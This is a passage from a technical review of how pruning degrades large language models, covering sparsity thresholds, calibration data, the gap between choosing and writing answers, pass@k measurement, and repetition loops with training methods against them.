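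Raising sparsity from 60% to 70% does much more damage. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B at 70% sparsity has a perplexity of 69.9 when pruned with Wanda and 26.0 with SparseGPT, compared with 5.5 for the dense model.

The decline is clearer in answers that require long reasoning. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to prune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason in writing before answering. They tested it on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), FOLIO (whether a conclusion follows from given statements), Temporal Sequences (working out when an event could have happened) and MuSiQue (questions that combine several facts, here without documents to consult).

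| Sparsity | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 21.8 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 81.3 | 99.6 | 21.7 |
| 30% | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 | 21.4 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 12.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 6.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 0.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 0.9 |

Up to 30% sparsity, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each score comes from a single run, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a language model rated the written reasoning slightly higher after Wanda had removed 20% of the weights (2.63 compared with 2.50), a difference that could also be due to chance.

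Beyond 30% sparsity, scores on the four tests drop at different points. The score on MuSiQue, which depends on remembered facts, falls by a third by 40%. The AIME score falls by more than half between 40% and 50%, and reaches zero at 60%. The model still gets 95.6% on Temporal Sequences at 60%, but only 15.6% at 70%. FOLIO has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. The model's FOLIO score of 11.8% at 80% sparsity suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

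When the model collapsed, it usually looped. One sample cycled through an argument about whether Beethoven is a conductor, and another repeated only "The conclusion is true." At about these ratios, smaller reasoning models also start to run on without finishing. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model left 3.8% of its answers unfinished at 50% sparsity and 16.8% at 60%, on problems that its dense version could solve.

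### Why no single ratio is safe

These results suggest that removing about a tenth of a model's layers can seriously harm its text, and removing a quarter can destroy it. Width pruning does serious harm by about 30%. Unstructured pruning often leaves text nearly intact at 30%, hurts performance on difficult tasks between 40% and 60%, and ruins most writing by 70%. These ranges are rough and apply to models without recovery training. Savings also differ between methods at the same pruning ratio, because the scattered zeros from unstructured pruning save memory only with a special storage format.

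The kind of pruning matters within a single model. When Zhang and colleagues deleted nine layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, about 25% of its parameters, its summaries scored 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. When they instead narrowed every layer, removing 29.5% of the parameters, the summaries scored 7.0, compared with 8.8 for the unpruned model. The GSM8K score fell below 3% in both cases, but it was 14.1% when they removed 29.4% of the parameters by deleting three layers and reducing width. The best choice therefore depends on what the model has to write.

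The threshold can also depend on the method. *From Layers to Submodules* (2026) compares ways of replacing layers, or parts of layers, with something smaller. At a compression ratio of 12.5%, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on GSM8K fell from 84.0% to 12.7% with one method and to 60.7% with another. The choice of method made almost no difference at 25%, where five of the methods left the score below 3%.

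*Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) reports a similar gap, counting an answer as degenerate if at least 80% of its four-word sequences are repeats. At a target sparsity of 50%, the existing method TEAL made 96% to 99% of answers to math problems degenerate, depending on the model. The paper's method kept the figure below 10%. The comparison used four prompts at a time, so the result may not hold for models that serve one request at a time.

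Larger models sometimes withstand more pruning. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used Wanda to delete half the weights in the gate projections, one of the three matrices in each MLP, of Qwen models of different sizes. Average accuracy on six math tests fell from 10.4% to 1.9% in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 37.7% to 21.1% in the 3-billion one, but only from 40.2% to 39.4% in the 7-billion one. A large model can still fail, as the 70-billion-parameter model did when it scored zero on AIME at 60% sparsity.

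Pruning also harms some writing tasks more than others. After He and colleagues removed eight attention layers from Mistral-7B, the model kept three-quarters of its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Its score on MBPP, a set of small programming problems, fell from 13.8% to 0.4%. One reason may be that a single misplaced symbol can make a program fail its tests, while a math explanation can contain a clumsy sentence and still reach the right number.

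### The effect of calibration data

The choice of calibration data can matter more than the pruning ratio. Salim and colleagues showed this by changing only the 32 texts they used to score heads and neurons. A model that had lost 10% of its width scored 70.8% on GSM8K's test problems when the texts were GSM8K training problems, but 18.7% when they were passages from books. Even at a pruning ratio of 40%, the model calibrated on math scored 36.9%, about twice the score of the model calibrated on books at 10%.

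The scoring rule is a likely explanation. It estimates how much each neuron affects the model's predictions on the calibration texts, so a neuron that helps with arithmetic will look unimportant if the texts contain no arithmetic. The choice of texts also affected how often the output broke down. At 50% pruning, about 10% of the math-calibrated model's GSM8K answers were degenerate, compared with 51% of the book-calibrated model's.

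Matching the calibration data to one task didn't noticeably harm the others. At a pruning ratio of 10%, the two models were within a percentage point of each other on IFEval and on the average of MMLU and ARC. But matching didn't protect instruction-following either, as the share of degenerate answers on IFEval rose in almost the same way whichever calibration texts Salim and colleagues used.

Reasoning models perform better after pruning when they are calibrated on reasoning text like their own. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested SparseGPT at 60% sparsity and with patterns that zero half the weights in each small group. Performance dropped sharply with calibration on pretraining text. Calibrating on reasoning the model had written itself gave scores 31% to 48% higher than calibrating on C4, a widely used collection of web text.

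General text isn't always worse calibration data than math problems. When *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) pruned whole experts, calibrating with C4 gave an average of 50.3% on MathQA and MMLU, and calibrating with math problems gave 49.7%. Both tests are multiple-choice, so they don't test whether the model could still write out a solution. The effect of calibration data also varies among tests that need little writing. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), nine calibration sets gave similar results for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but very different results for classifying the sentiment of reviews.

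## Why pruned models can pick an answer they cannot write

Pruning can leave a model's multiple-choice scores almost unchanged while destroying much of its ability to write an answer. He et al. showed this by removing either eight attention layers or eight MLP layers from Mistral-7B without retraining it. They gave each version five multiple-choice tests and five that require writing.

| Test | Dense model | Without 8 attention layers | Without 8 MLP layers |
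|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiple-choice average** | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85.9 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| **Generation average** | 22.3 | 13.2 | 0.8 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |

Part of the gap comes from guessing, which would score about 40% on the five multiple-choice tests and almost nothing on the generation tests. Correcting for guessing narrows the gap only a little. Without the MLP layers, the model lost 17% of its multiple-choice score above the guessing level and 96% of its generation score.

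He and colleagues also pruned a version of Mistral that finds relevant documents by comparing hidden states, a task that requires no writing. Its average score fell from 58.9 to 56.8 without the MLP layers and to 53.4 without the attention layers. Removing MLP layers therefore harmed retrieval less than removing attention layers did, although it harmed generation far more.

Other kinds of pruning produce a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues removed 21% of Qwen3-8B's parameters by deleting three layers and narrowing the rest. The model's multiple-choice average fell from 79.0 to 69.4, while its generation average fell from 75.2 to 16.2.

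A model can also keep its multiple-choice score without keeping the ability behind it. *Large Models for Small Devices* (2026) tested small models on 100 BoolQ questions, 70 of which had the answer "yes". A pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA fine-tuning scored 71%, close to the dense model's 75%, but it answered "yes" 97% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on "yes" and "no" questions, fell from 67.9% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Mistral's 86% on BoolQ is more convincing, because a model that always gives the same answer could not score that high.

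The gap between picking and writing an answer appears even when the questions are the same, so it isn't explained by written tests having harder questions. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on the same MMLU questions in both formats, with a single layer removed in each test. When the test compared the probabilities of the supplied options, only losing one of the first few layers did much harm. When the model had to generate text until it reached an answer, losing a middle or later layer could also cause a large drop in score.

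### How a small change produces a different token

Men and colleagues guessed that generation suffers more because errors accumulate as the model writes, but they left the cause open. He and colleagues proposed a fuller explanation. They followed the effect of pruning through the three stages that lead to a token: the hidden state h, the logits z and the probabilities p. At each stage, they measured how far the vector turned, using one minus the cosine similarity between the original and the changed vector. For a small change Δh in the hidden state, this deviation is approximately:

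1 − cos(h, h + Δh) ≈ ‖Δh⊥‖² / (2‖h‖²)

Δh⊥ is the part of the change at right angles to h. The rest only makes the vector longer or shorter, which doesn't affect cosine similarity. Because the formula squares the lengths, a small change produces a much smaller deviation. If Δh⊥ is a tenth as long as h, the deviation is 0.01/2 = 0.005, and the cosine similarity is still 0.995.

The same formula applies to the logits, with z in place of h. He and colleagues found that the final matrix, which turns hidden states into logits, made the sideways part smaller relative to the whole vector. The logits therefore stayed about as similar to the originals as the hidden states did.

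Probabilities behave differently. If q is the next-token distribution after pruning and T is the temperature, the deviation is approximately:

1 − cos(p, q) ≈ Varᵣ(Δz) / (2T²), where rᵢ = pᵢ² / Σⱼ pⱼ²

Varᵣ(Δz) is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by rᵢ. Squaring the probabilities puts nearly all the weight on the most probable tokens, so the deviation is large when pruning changes their logits by different amounts. If pruning lowered every logit by 0.3, the variance would be zero and the probabilities would stay the same.

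Suppose three tokens have logits of 5.0, 4.8 and 2.0, and pruning changes them to 4.7, 4.8 and 2.0. The cosine similarity between the two sets of logits is 0.9995. At T = 1, the probabilities change from 0.535, 0.438 and 0.027 to 0.460, 0.509 and 0.031, and their cosine similarity is 0.989. The probabilities therefore deviate from a similarity of 1 by 0.011, about 23 times the logits' deviation of about 0.0005. The second token is now the most probable, so greedy decoding writes a different token.

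KL divergence follows almost the same rule, except that it weights each token by its probability instead of the squared probability:

KL(p‖q) ≈ Varₚ(Δz) / (2T²)

In the example, both the approximation and the exact calculation give a KL divergence of about 0.011.

A multiple-choice test avoids most of this disturbance because it scores only the option letters. He et al. found that these letters were usually not among the most probable tokens, since the model would have started its answer another way. Pruning changed the letters' log-probabilities less than those of the most probable tokens, and the same letter often remained the most probable of the four.

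When the model writes, it also reads back its own changed tokens, and attention carries their errors into the next step. For each earlier token i, an attention head has a stored vector vᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and its output is the weighted sum o = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ. If pruning disturbs both, the change in the output is approximately:

Δo ≈ Σᵢ αᵢΔvᵢ + Σᵢ Δαᵢvᵢ

The first sum comes from errors in the stored vectors, and the second from giving earlier tokens the wrong amount of attention. Some of these errors arise while the model reads the prompt, so they affect multiple-choice tests too. But the prompt's errors stay fixed once the model has read it, while the tokens the model writes keep adding new ones.

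### What the explanation leaves open

He and colleagues took their main measurements on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At each step as the dense model wrote, they replaced one layer with its pruned version, or removed it, and compared the output at that point with the original. They converted both outputs directly into logits and probabilities, as if no layers followed. Hidden states and logits stayed very similar for every layer except the first and last, but the probabilities often changed greatly. The formulas also closely matched the measured deviations.

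These results show that a change can look negligible in the hidden state and still be large in the probabilities. They don't show how much damage builds up when many layers are missing, because only one was missing at a time. They also exclude the effect of errors feeding back into later text, since the dense model always generated the text. In a complete model, later layers might reduce or enlarge the change before it reaches the output.

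He and colleagues tested one whole pruned model, with eight attention layers removed. Its hidden states, logits and probabilities were much closer to the dense model's at the first generated token than at later ones. This fits the idea that errors feed back into later tokens, but the result came from a single prompt, the problem about Natalia's clips. Two models that had written different words would also have different hidden states, even if both were writing well. A better test would run the pruned model on the dense model's text as well as its own, to separate the effect of the missing layers from that of earlier mistakes.

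He and colleagues' comparison with quantization shows why a difference between two outputs does not always mean damage. The quantized model stayed close to the dense one in the early steps, then its KL divergence jumped. They attribute most of the jump to redundant text the model wrote after answering the question.

Softmax keeps tokens in the same order as their logits, so it also can't be what makes greedy decoding fail. In the three-token example, the second token had already overtaken the first before softmax was applied. Cosine similarity barely changed because it compares the whole vector, and a swap between two leading tokens would affect it even less in a real vocabulary of about 150,000. For greedy decoding, the formulas mainly explain why the damage is hard to see in the hidden states and logits. In sampling, the change in probabilities directly affects how often the model picks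 each token.

The size of the contrast between logits and probabilities also depends on the average value of the logits, which is arbitrary because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example, adding 100 to every logit would raise the cosine similarity between the logits from 0.9995 to 0.999999, making the apparent amplification hundreds of times greater.

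Other evidence suggests that the damage occurs mostly while the model writes. Zhang and colleagues point to a variant of ShortGPT that reads the prompt with the pruned model but generates each token with all the layers. This restored much of the lost quality. The full model both makes better choices at each step and avoids feeding errors back into later steps, and the result doesn't show which matters more.

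The amount a model has to write can't fully explain which scores fall after pruning. Gromov and colleagues prompted pruned versions of Llama-2-70B to write out their reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed fairly level over a wide range of pruning ratios, just as it did when the models answered directly. Yet any amount of pruning lowered scores on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense that requires no writing.

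The MMLU result is weaker than it first appears, because the dense model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 69% when it answered directly. Its written score could therefore fall only about 18 points before reaching the 25% expected from guessing. Still, the kind of task clearly matters. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* found that removing a single layer could sharply reduce math and code scores while leaving summaries largely unharmed, although all three tasks require the model to write.

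### Answers that survive only as options

A change in the probabilities doesn't show whether the right answer became very improbable or lost narrowly to another token. Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) asked an early version of this question in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?* They compared LoRA with learned prompts, which add trained vectors to the input and leave the model unchanged. They reasoned that if a prompt was enough to restore the answers, compression had displaced the knowledge rather than erased it.

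On LLaMA-7B quantized to 3 bits, the best learned prompts raised average accuracy from 57.6% to 58.8%, while LoRA reached 58.1%. After SparseGPT removed half the weights, the best methods gained only about 0.4% on average, too little to settle the question for pruned models. The tests were also multiple-choice, so they couldn't show whether a model had kept an answer but lost the ability to write it.

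In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested that directly by asking a model the same questions before and after pruning. They used Wanda to set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero. The questions came from the TyDiQA dataset, 200 in each of nine languages. Each prompt contained a passage, a question and an instruction to answer in a few words.

In the written version, the model used greedy decoding, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. In the multiple-choice version, Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the reference answer and three wrong ones. They tested several languages because the same pruning harmed some much more than others. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili.

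Wen and colleagues then took only the questions the dense model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, many became "MC-only", meaning the model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. This happened to 12% of the questions in English, 34% in Russian, 35% in Arabic, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. The pruned model rarely got a question wrong in both formats.

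The English figure is surprisingly high given that accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The pruned model probably also got some questions right that the dense model had got wrong. These gains can offset most of the losses in the average, as with the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted.

Wen and colleagues ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability at the start of the answer. For MC-only questions, the first token of the reference answer had a median rank of 3.5 out of 151,936, compared with 17 for questions that the dense model had already failed. They therefore describe many of the lost answers as demoted rather than erased.

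In one example, the models were asked when the Azores were discovered. The dense model wrote "Around 1427", which matched the reference. The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although it still ranked the first token of the reference answer third and chose the right option from a list. Its written answer is vague rather than false, since 1427 is in the 15th century. Some of the MC-only cases may therefore be changes of wording that the scoring rule counts as errors. The first token's rank is also weak evidence on its own, because a word like "Around" could begin many answers.

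### Controls for an easier format

Multiple-choice questions might be easier. Written scores might then have more room to fall, or the options might give the answer away. Wen and colleagues tested several versions of this objection.

They added a format halfway between the other two, in which the prompt listed the four possible answers but the model still had to write one. They then divided each drop in accuracy by the largest drop possible in that format. The resulting fraction was smaller when the format gave more help, averaging 0.21 for answers written without a list, 0.10 for answers written with a list and 0.05 for multiple-choice scoring.

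Accuracy rose from 46.9% with no list of options to 75.8% with a list that included the right answer. It was only 42.2% with a list of three wrong answers and 32.1% with four unrelated ones. The benefit therefore came from having the right answer available to copy, rather than from seeing what kind of answer to give. A user asking a question normally can't provide that answer.

Wen and colleagues also replaced the wrong options with ones spelled more like the right answer. The pruned model's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 86.8% with the ordinary options to 82.1%, but the MC-only share hardly changed (27.2% to 26.5%). A model could still sometimes find the right option just by favoring the one it had recently read, because the wrong options were answers to other questions and most of them probably didn't appear in the passage.

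The model could usually find the answer in the passage it was given, so the experiment measures whether pruning damages its ability to use and write that answer. It doesn't establish that facts stored in the weights survive pruning.

The same pattern appeared in other models. The MC-only share was 38.7% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, compared with 28.1% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B's share was 31.9% on XQuAD, a second multilingual dataset. Calibrating Wanda on several languages instead of English alone raised accuracy in both formats but left the gap between them almost unchanged, at 43.6 points compared with 43.8.

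Wen and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice as in writing. These models often couldn't pick the right answer even from a list, so they do seem to have lost it. Only the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models clearly kept their ability to choose while losing the ability to write. One possible reason is that larger models store the same information in more places. But size can't be the only factor, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than these two Qwen models and also showed a large gap between choosing and writing.

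### Bringing the answer back

If the correct answer has fallen only to third or fourth place, looking beyond the most probable token should find it. Wen and colleagues tested this on 100 questions per language. They used beam search, which extends the most probable partial answers in parallel, and kept five at a time. They also drew ten answers with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. A question counted as recoverable if any of the five beam-search answers or ten sampled answers was correct.

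| Accuracy across nine languages | Dense model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Any of ten sampled answers | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points with greedy decoding and 2.9 points with beam search, but it hardly affected the chance that at least one of ten samples was correct. In Swahili, the pruned model answered 39% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, while beam search found the right answer for 55% and sampling for 74%.

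These figures overstate the benefit to users, because someone has to know the right answer to pick it from the ten samples. They do show what the model can still produce. Ten samples recovered, on average, 31.4% of the pruned model's greedy-decoding errors, compared with 19.5% of the dense model's. The extra errors that pruning caused were therefore easier to recover than the errors the model made before pruning.

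Sampling recovered 59% of greedy failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu. Bengali also had the highest MC-only share, so a model that can choose an answer from a list may still fail to produce it in ten attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the recovery figures include questions that the dense model couldn't answer either. Even so, "demoted" seems to describe the Swahili errors better than the Bengali ones.

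Including one worked example in the prompt also helped, cutting the gap in written accuracy between the dense and pruned models from 23.5 to 5.5 percentage points in Swahili, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. In Bengali, the gap narrowed only from 10.0 to 7.5.

An example can't restore deleted weights, so the pruned model must have kept much of what it needed to answer. But the example also shows the model how answers should look. If a model had been writing "the 15th century" where the reference gave a year, an example with a precise date could correct the wording without helping the model find the right answer.

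### When the answer is a whole solution

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea from short answers to complete solutions. They sampled up to 64 attempts at each problem from the version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with four layers removed and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Pruned model, pass@k (%) | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 | Dense model, one greedy attempt |
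|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.0 | 72.9 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| MATH-500 | 17.7 | 33.4 | 46.9 | 58.6 | 89.4 |
| HumanEval | 2.7 | 6.0 | 11.6 | 20.1 | 75.0 |
| MBPP | 6.6 | 15.2 | 25.3 | 35.0 | 80.5 |

On GSM8K, the pruned model with 64 attempts scored higher than the dense model with one. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that pruning made correct solutions less likely without removing them. The pruned model can evidently still solve most of these problems some of the time, but comparing its 64 attempts with the dense model's single attempt greatly understates the damage from pruning.

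The main problem is that 64 attempts can turn a very unreliable model into an apparently strong one. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, consider a problem that a model solves with probability p on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the model solves a problem one time in 20, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, but a user who asks once will get a wrong answer 95% of the time.

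An unpruned model also benefits from extra attempts. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Base solved 33.3% of the competition problems in OlympiadBench with one attempt and 67.6% with 64. A fair comparison would give the pruned and unpruned models the same number of attempts. With one attempt each, the pruned model is far behind the unpruned one on GSM8K.

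A model can also guess a short numerical answer correctly by luck. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems whose answers had only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts, an ordinary model got every one right. Guessing at random among 30 equally likely values would give a pass@64 of 89%. GSM8K has a wider range of answers, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the pruned model's 91.2%, but some of its correct answers may have come from faulty reasoning.

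*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32 for this reason. At k = 32, the pruned model scored 88.6% on GSM8K, about the same as the dense model scored with a single attempt.

To account for reliability, Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 64 attempts per problem, the first scores almost 100% and the second still scores 50%. But Cover@0.8 is zero for the first and 50% for the second. This measure could show whether pruning had made all of a model's solutions less reliable or had removed some entirely.

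Open-ended writing also improved when Zhang and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. On a 1-to-10 scale, the pruned model's summaries averaged 3.4 with one attempt and 8.9 with the best of 64, which matched the dense model's score with one attempt. Its answers to Alpaca, a set of general instructions, rose from 2.9 to 5.8 but stayed below the dense model's 6.6. These gains are partly inflated, because choosing the highest of 64 scores favors answers the judge happened to overrate.

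Code is a stricter test of whether correct solutions survive, because a program is much harder to guess than a number. On HumanEval, 64 attempts raised the score from 2.7% to 20.1%, so the pruned model could still write some correct programs. But about four-fifths of the problems remained unsolved, compared with a quarter for the dense model's single attempt. On MATH-500, which has harder problems than GSM8K, the pruned model was still 31 points behind the dense model after 64 attempts. The missing solutions may have become too rare to appear in 64 attempts, or pruning may have damaged the arithmetic they depend on.

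Demotion therefore explains much of the loss on GSM8K but less of the loss on harder math and code. Guided by this explanation, Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the pruned model by training it on its own samples, with the dense model as the teacher.

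## Repetition loops and training against them

Dense language models also get stuck in repetition loops, and most of what researchers know about the problem comes from studying dense models. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages. They counted a text as looping if it ended in at least three copies of the same phrase. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.7% of the texts, while nucleus sampling at p = 0.95 produced them in 0.36%, close to the 0.28% they found in human writing.

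### Why repetition feeds itself

A language model usually gives a phrase a higher probability with each consecutive repetition. Holtzman and colleagues saw this with nearly every phrase they tried, even random ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by repeating sentences 100 times and recording the probability that a 750-million-parameter model gave to each word. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the words. The probabilities kept climbing with further copies until they reached a ceiling, and they climbed fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to write such sentences, which makes it prone to repetition loops.

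Nucleus sampling makes loops rarer, but it can also trap a model in a loop that has already started. If the loop's next token reaches a probability of p, it is the only token in the nucleus, so the model has to choose it. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, call such a position locked. They fed repeated sentences to eleven open models and calculated which positions would be locked at p = 0.9. Depending on the model, half the sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 repetitions. Sampling from all tokens never locks a position, but the model can still take very long to escape the loop.

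Researchers disagree about why language models repeat themselves. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, attributed repetition to the standard training objective, which rewards a model for predicting the next token of existing text but doesn't evaluate text the model generates itself. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two other explanations. One is that models learn to repeat from repetitive training text. The other is that repetition comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

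These explanations are compatible, since repetition in the training text affects whether induction heads form. The direct evidence for induction heads' role in looping is mixed. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), switching them off at the start of a loop reduced repetition, but switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced it somewhat. Looping decreased as training data improved, although *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that it has returned in models that reason at length.

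### Three earlier training methods

Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for giving probability to unwanted tokens. At each position, the loss is:

L = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over every token c that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. With α = 1, an earlier token with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. A second, sequence-level version has the model write a continuation and penalizes the n-grams it repeats.

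In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argued that when α = 1 and an unwanted token's probability is above 0.5, training with the penalty starts to lower the probability of the correct token. Their formula doesn't support this, because the update it describes raises the correct token's logit, though it also raises the logits of all the other tokens except the unwanted one. Lee and colleagues make a related and stronger objection, that penalizing earlier tokens gives the model no guidance on what to write instead.

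Lin and colleagues' own method, ScaleGrad, makes the model work harder to predict new tokens. During training, it multiplies the probability of every token that hasn't yet appeared by a factor γ below 1, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. If S is the total probability of the new tokens, a new token with probability p counts as:

p̃ = γp / (γS + 1 − S)

Suppose the correct next token is new and has a probability of 0.5, and old tokens share the other 0.5. With γ = 0.2, training treats the correct token as if its probability were 0.1/0.6 ≈ 0.17, so the model has to raise it further to get the same loss. When the model writes, it uses its ordinary probabilities.

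Xu and colleagues aimed at the growth in probability itself. Their method, DITTO, takes a sentence from the training data, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and trains the model to find each copy less probable than the last:

L = −log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the probability of a token in copy n, and λ is usually 0.5. If a token has a probability of 0.8 in one copy, the loss is lowest when its probability in the next copy is 0.4.

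Xu and colleagues compared the three methods on continuations of Wikipedia articles, using greedy decoding. Ordinary training gave 4-gram repetition of 44.2%. Token-level unlikelihood training lowered it to 28.3%, ScaleGrad to 23.0% and DITTO to 22.0%, while human text had 1.1%. Adding the sequence-level penalty to unlikelihood training cut repetition to 7.6%, but the text often had little to do with the opening it was meant to continue. The text's MAUVE score, which measures similarity to human text, was 0.48, compared with 0.77 for DITTO. Crowd workers preferred DITTO's text to this version's in 65% of comparisons.

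### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee and colleagues designed their methods for pruned models, starting by distinguishing entering a loop from staying in it. They treat the last few tokens of a text as its current context. The contexts that lead back to the same repeated phrase make up the loop region. The entry risk, R, is the probability that a text reaches this region at least once before it ends.

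Whether the model stays in the loop depends on how the nucleus divides between two kinds of tokens. The loop mass, a, is the total probability of the tokens in the nucleus that continue the loop. The escape mass, e, is the total probability of those that leave it. Nucleus sampling ignores everything else, so the persistence, or the probability of staying in the loop for one more step, is:

ρ = a / (a + e)

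Lee and colleagues then limit the probability that a text becomes degenerate, meaning that one repeated phrase takes up at least a set share of it:

P(degenerate) ≤ R × ρ̄^ℓ

Here ρ̄ is the highest persistence in the loop, and ℓ is the number of consecutive steps needed to reach the threshold. The tests used 100-token texts and a threshold of 30%. A six-token phrase would need five copies to reach that threshold, or 24 tokens after the first copy, so 20 steps is a realistic length for an example.

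| | Weak loop | Strong loop |
|---|---|---|
| Loop mass, a | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Escape mass, e | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Persistence per step | 0.667 | 0.978 |
| Probability of staying for 20 steps | 0.0003 | 0.64 |

Both loops usually continue from one step to the next, but the strong one is about 2,000 times more likely to last 20 steps. It is also close to locking, which would happen if its loop mass came from a single token and rose to 0.90. That token would then fill the nucleus, and the escape mass would drop to zero.

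Lee and colleagues conclude that a moderate cut in persistence can prevent long loops even if the model still enters loops. How well this works depends on the length of the loop. Suppose training doubles the escape mass of the strong loop to 0.04 and lowers the loop mass to 0.86. The probability of lasting 20 steps falls from 0.64 to 0.40, which is a smaller improvement than halving the entry risk would bring. The probability of lasting 80 steps falls from 0.17 to 0.03, so at that length reducing persistence helps more than halving the entry risk.

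### Where the bound fails

The bound doesn't hold if a text can enter loops more than once. R counts only whether the text enters at all, but each new entry gives the model another chance to get stuck. For example, every text might enter the strong loop once and, if it escapes within 20 steps, enter it once more. R is then 1 and the bound is 0.64, but the probability that at least one visit lasts 20 steps is 1 − (1 − 0.64)² = 0.87.

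The correction replaces R with the expected number of entries. Each entry has a probability of at most ρ̄^ℓ of lasting ℓ steps, so summing over the entries gives a valid upper bound on the probability of a long loop. In the weak case, two entries give a bound of 0.0006, and the correction hardly matters. In the strong case, they give 1.28, which is useless because a probability can never exceed 1.

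Even the corrected version covers only unbroken loops. Lee and colleagues' definition of degeneration counts every copy of a phrase anywhere in the text, so a text that enters a loop twice for ten steps each time can cross the threshold as easily as one that stays in the loop for twenty steps.

The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it applies the highest persistence to every step, while a single good alternative in each cycle can be enough to end a loop. Chen and Wang show that the exact probability of a loop surviving is the product of the probabilities at its individual steps. If a six-token phrase is locked at five positions but has an even chance of escape at the sixth, the probability of four more copies is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The highest persistence is still 1, so the bound reduces to R and gives no information about how long the loop will last.

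### Changing two tokens

To test how much a loop depends on the moment the text enters it, Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with the dense Llama model and picked out those that looped. They replaced the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates. The model then regenerated the rest of the text.

| Share of texts that loop | Before | After changing two tokens |
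|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 26.6% | 10.8% |

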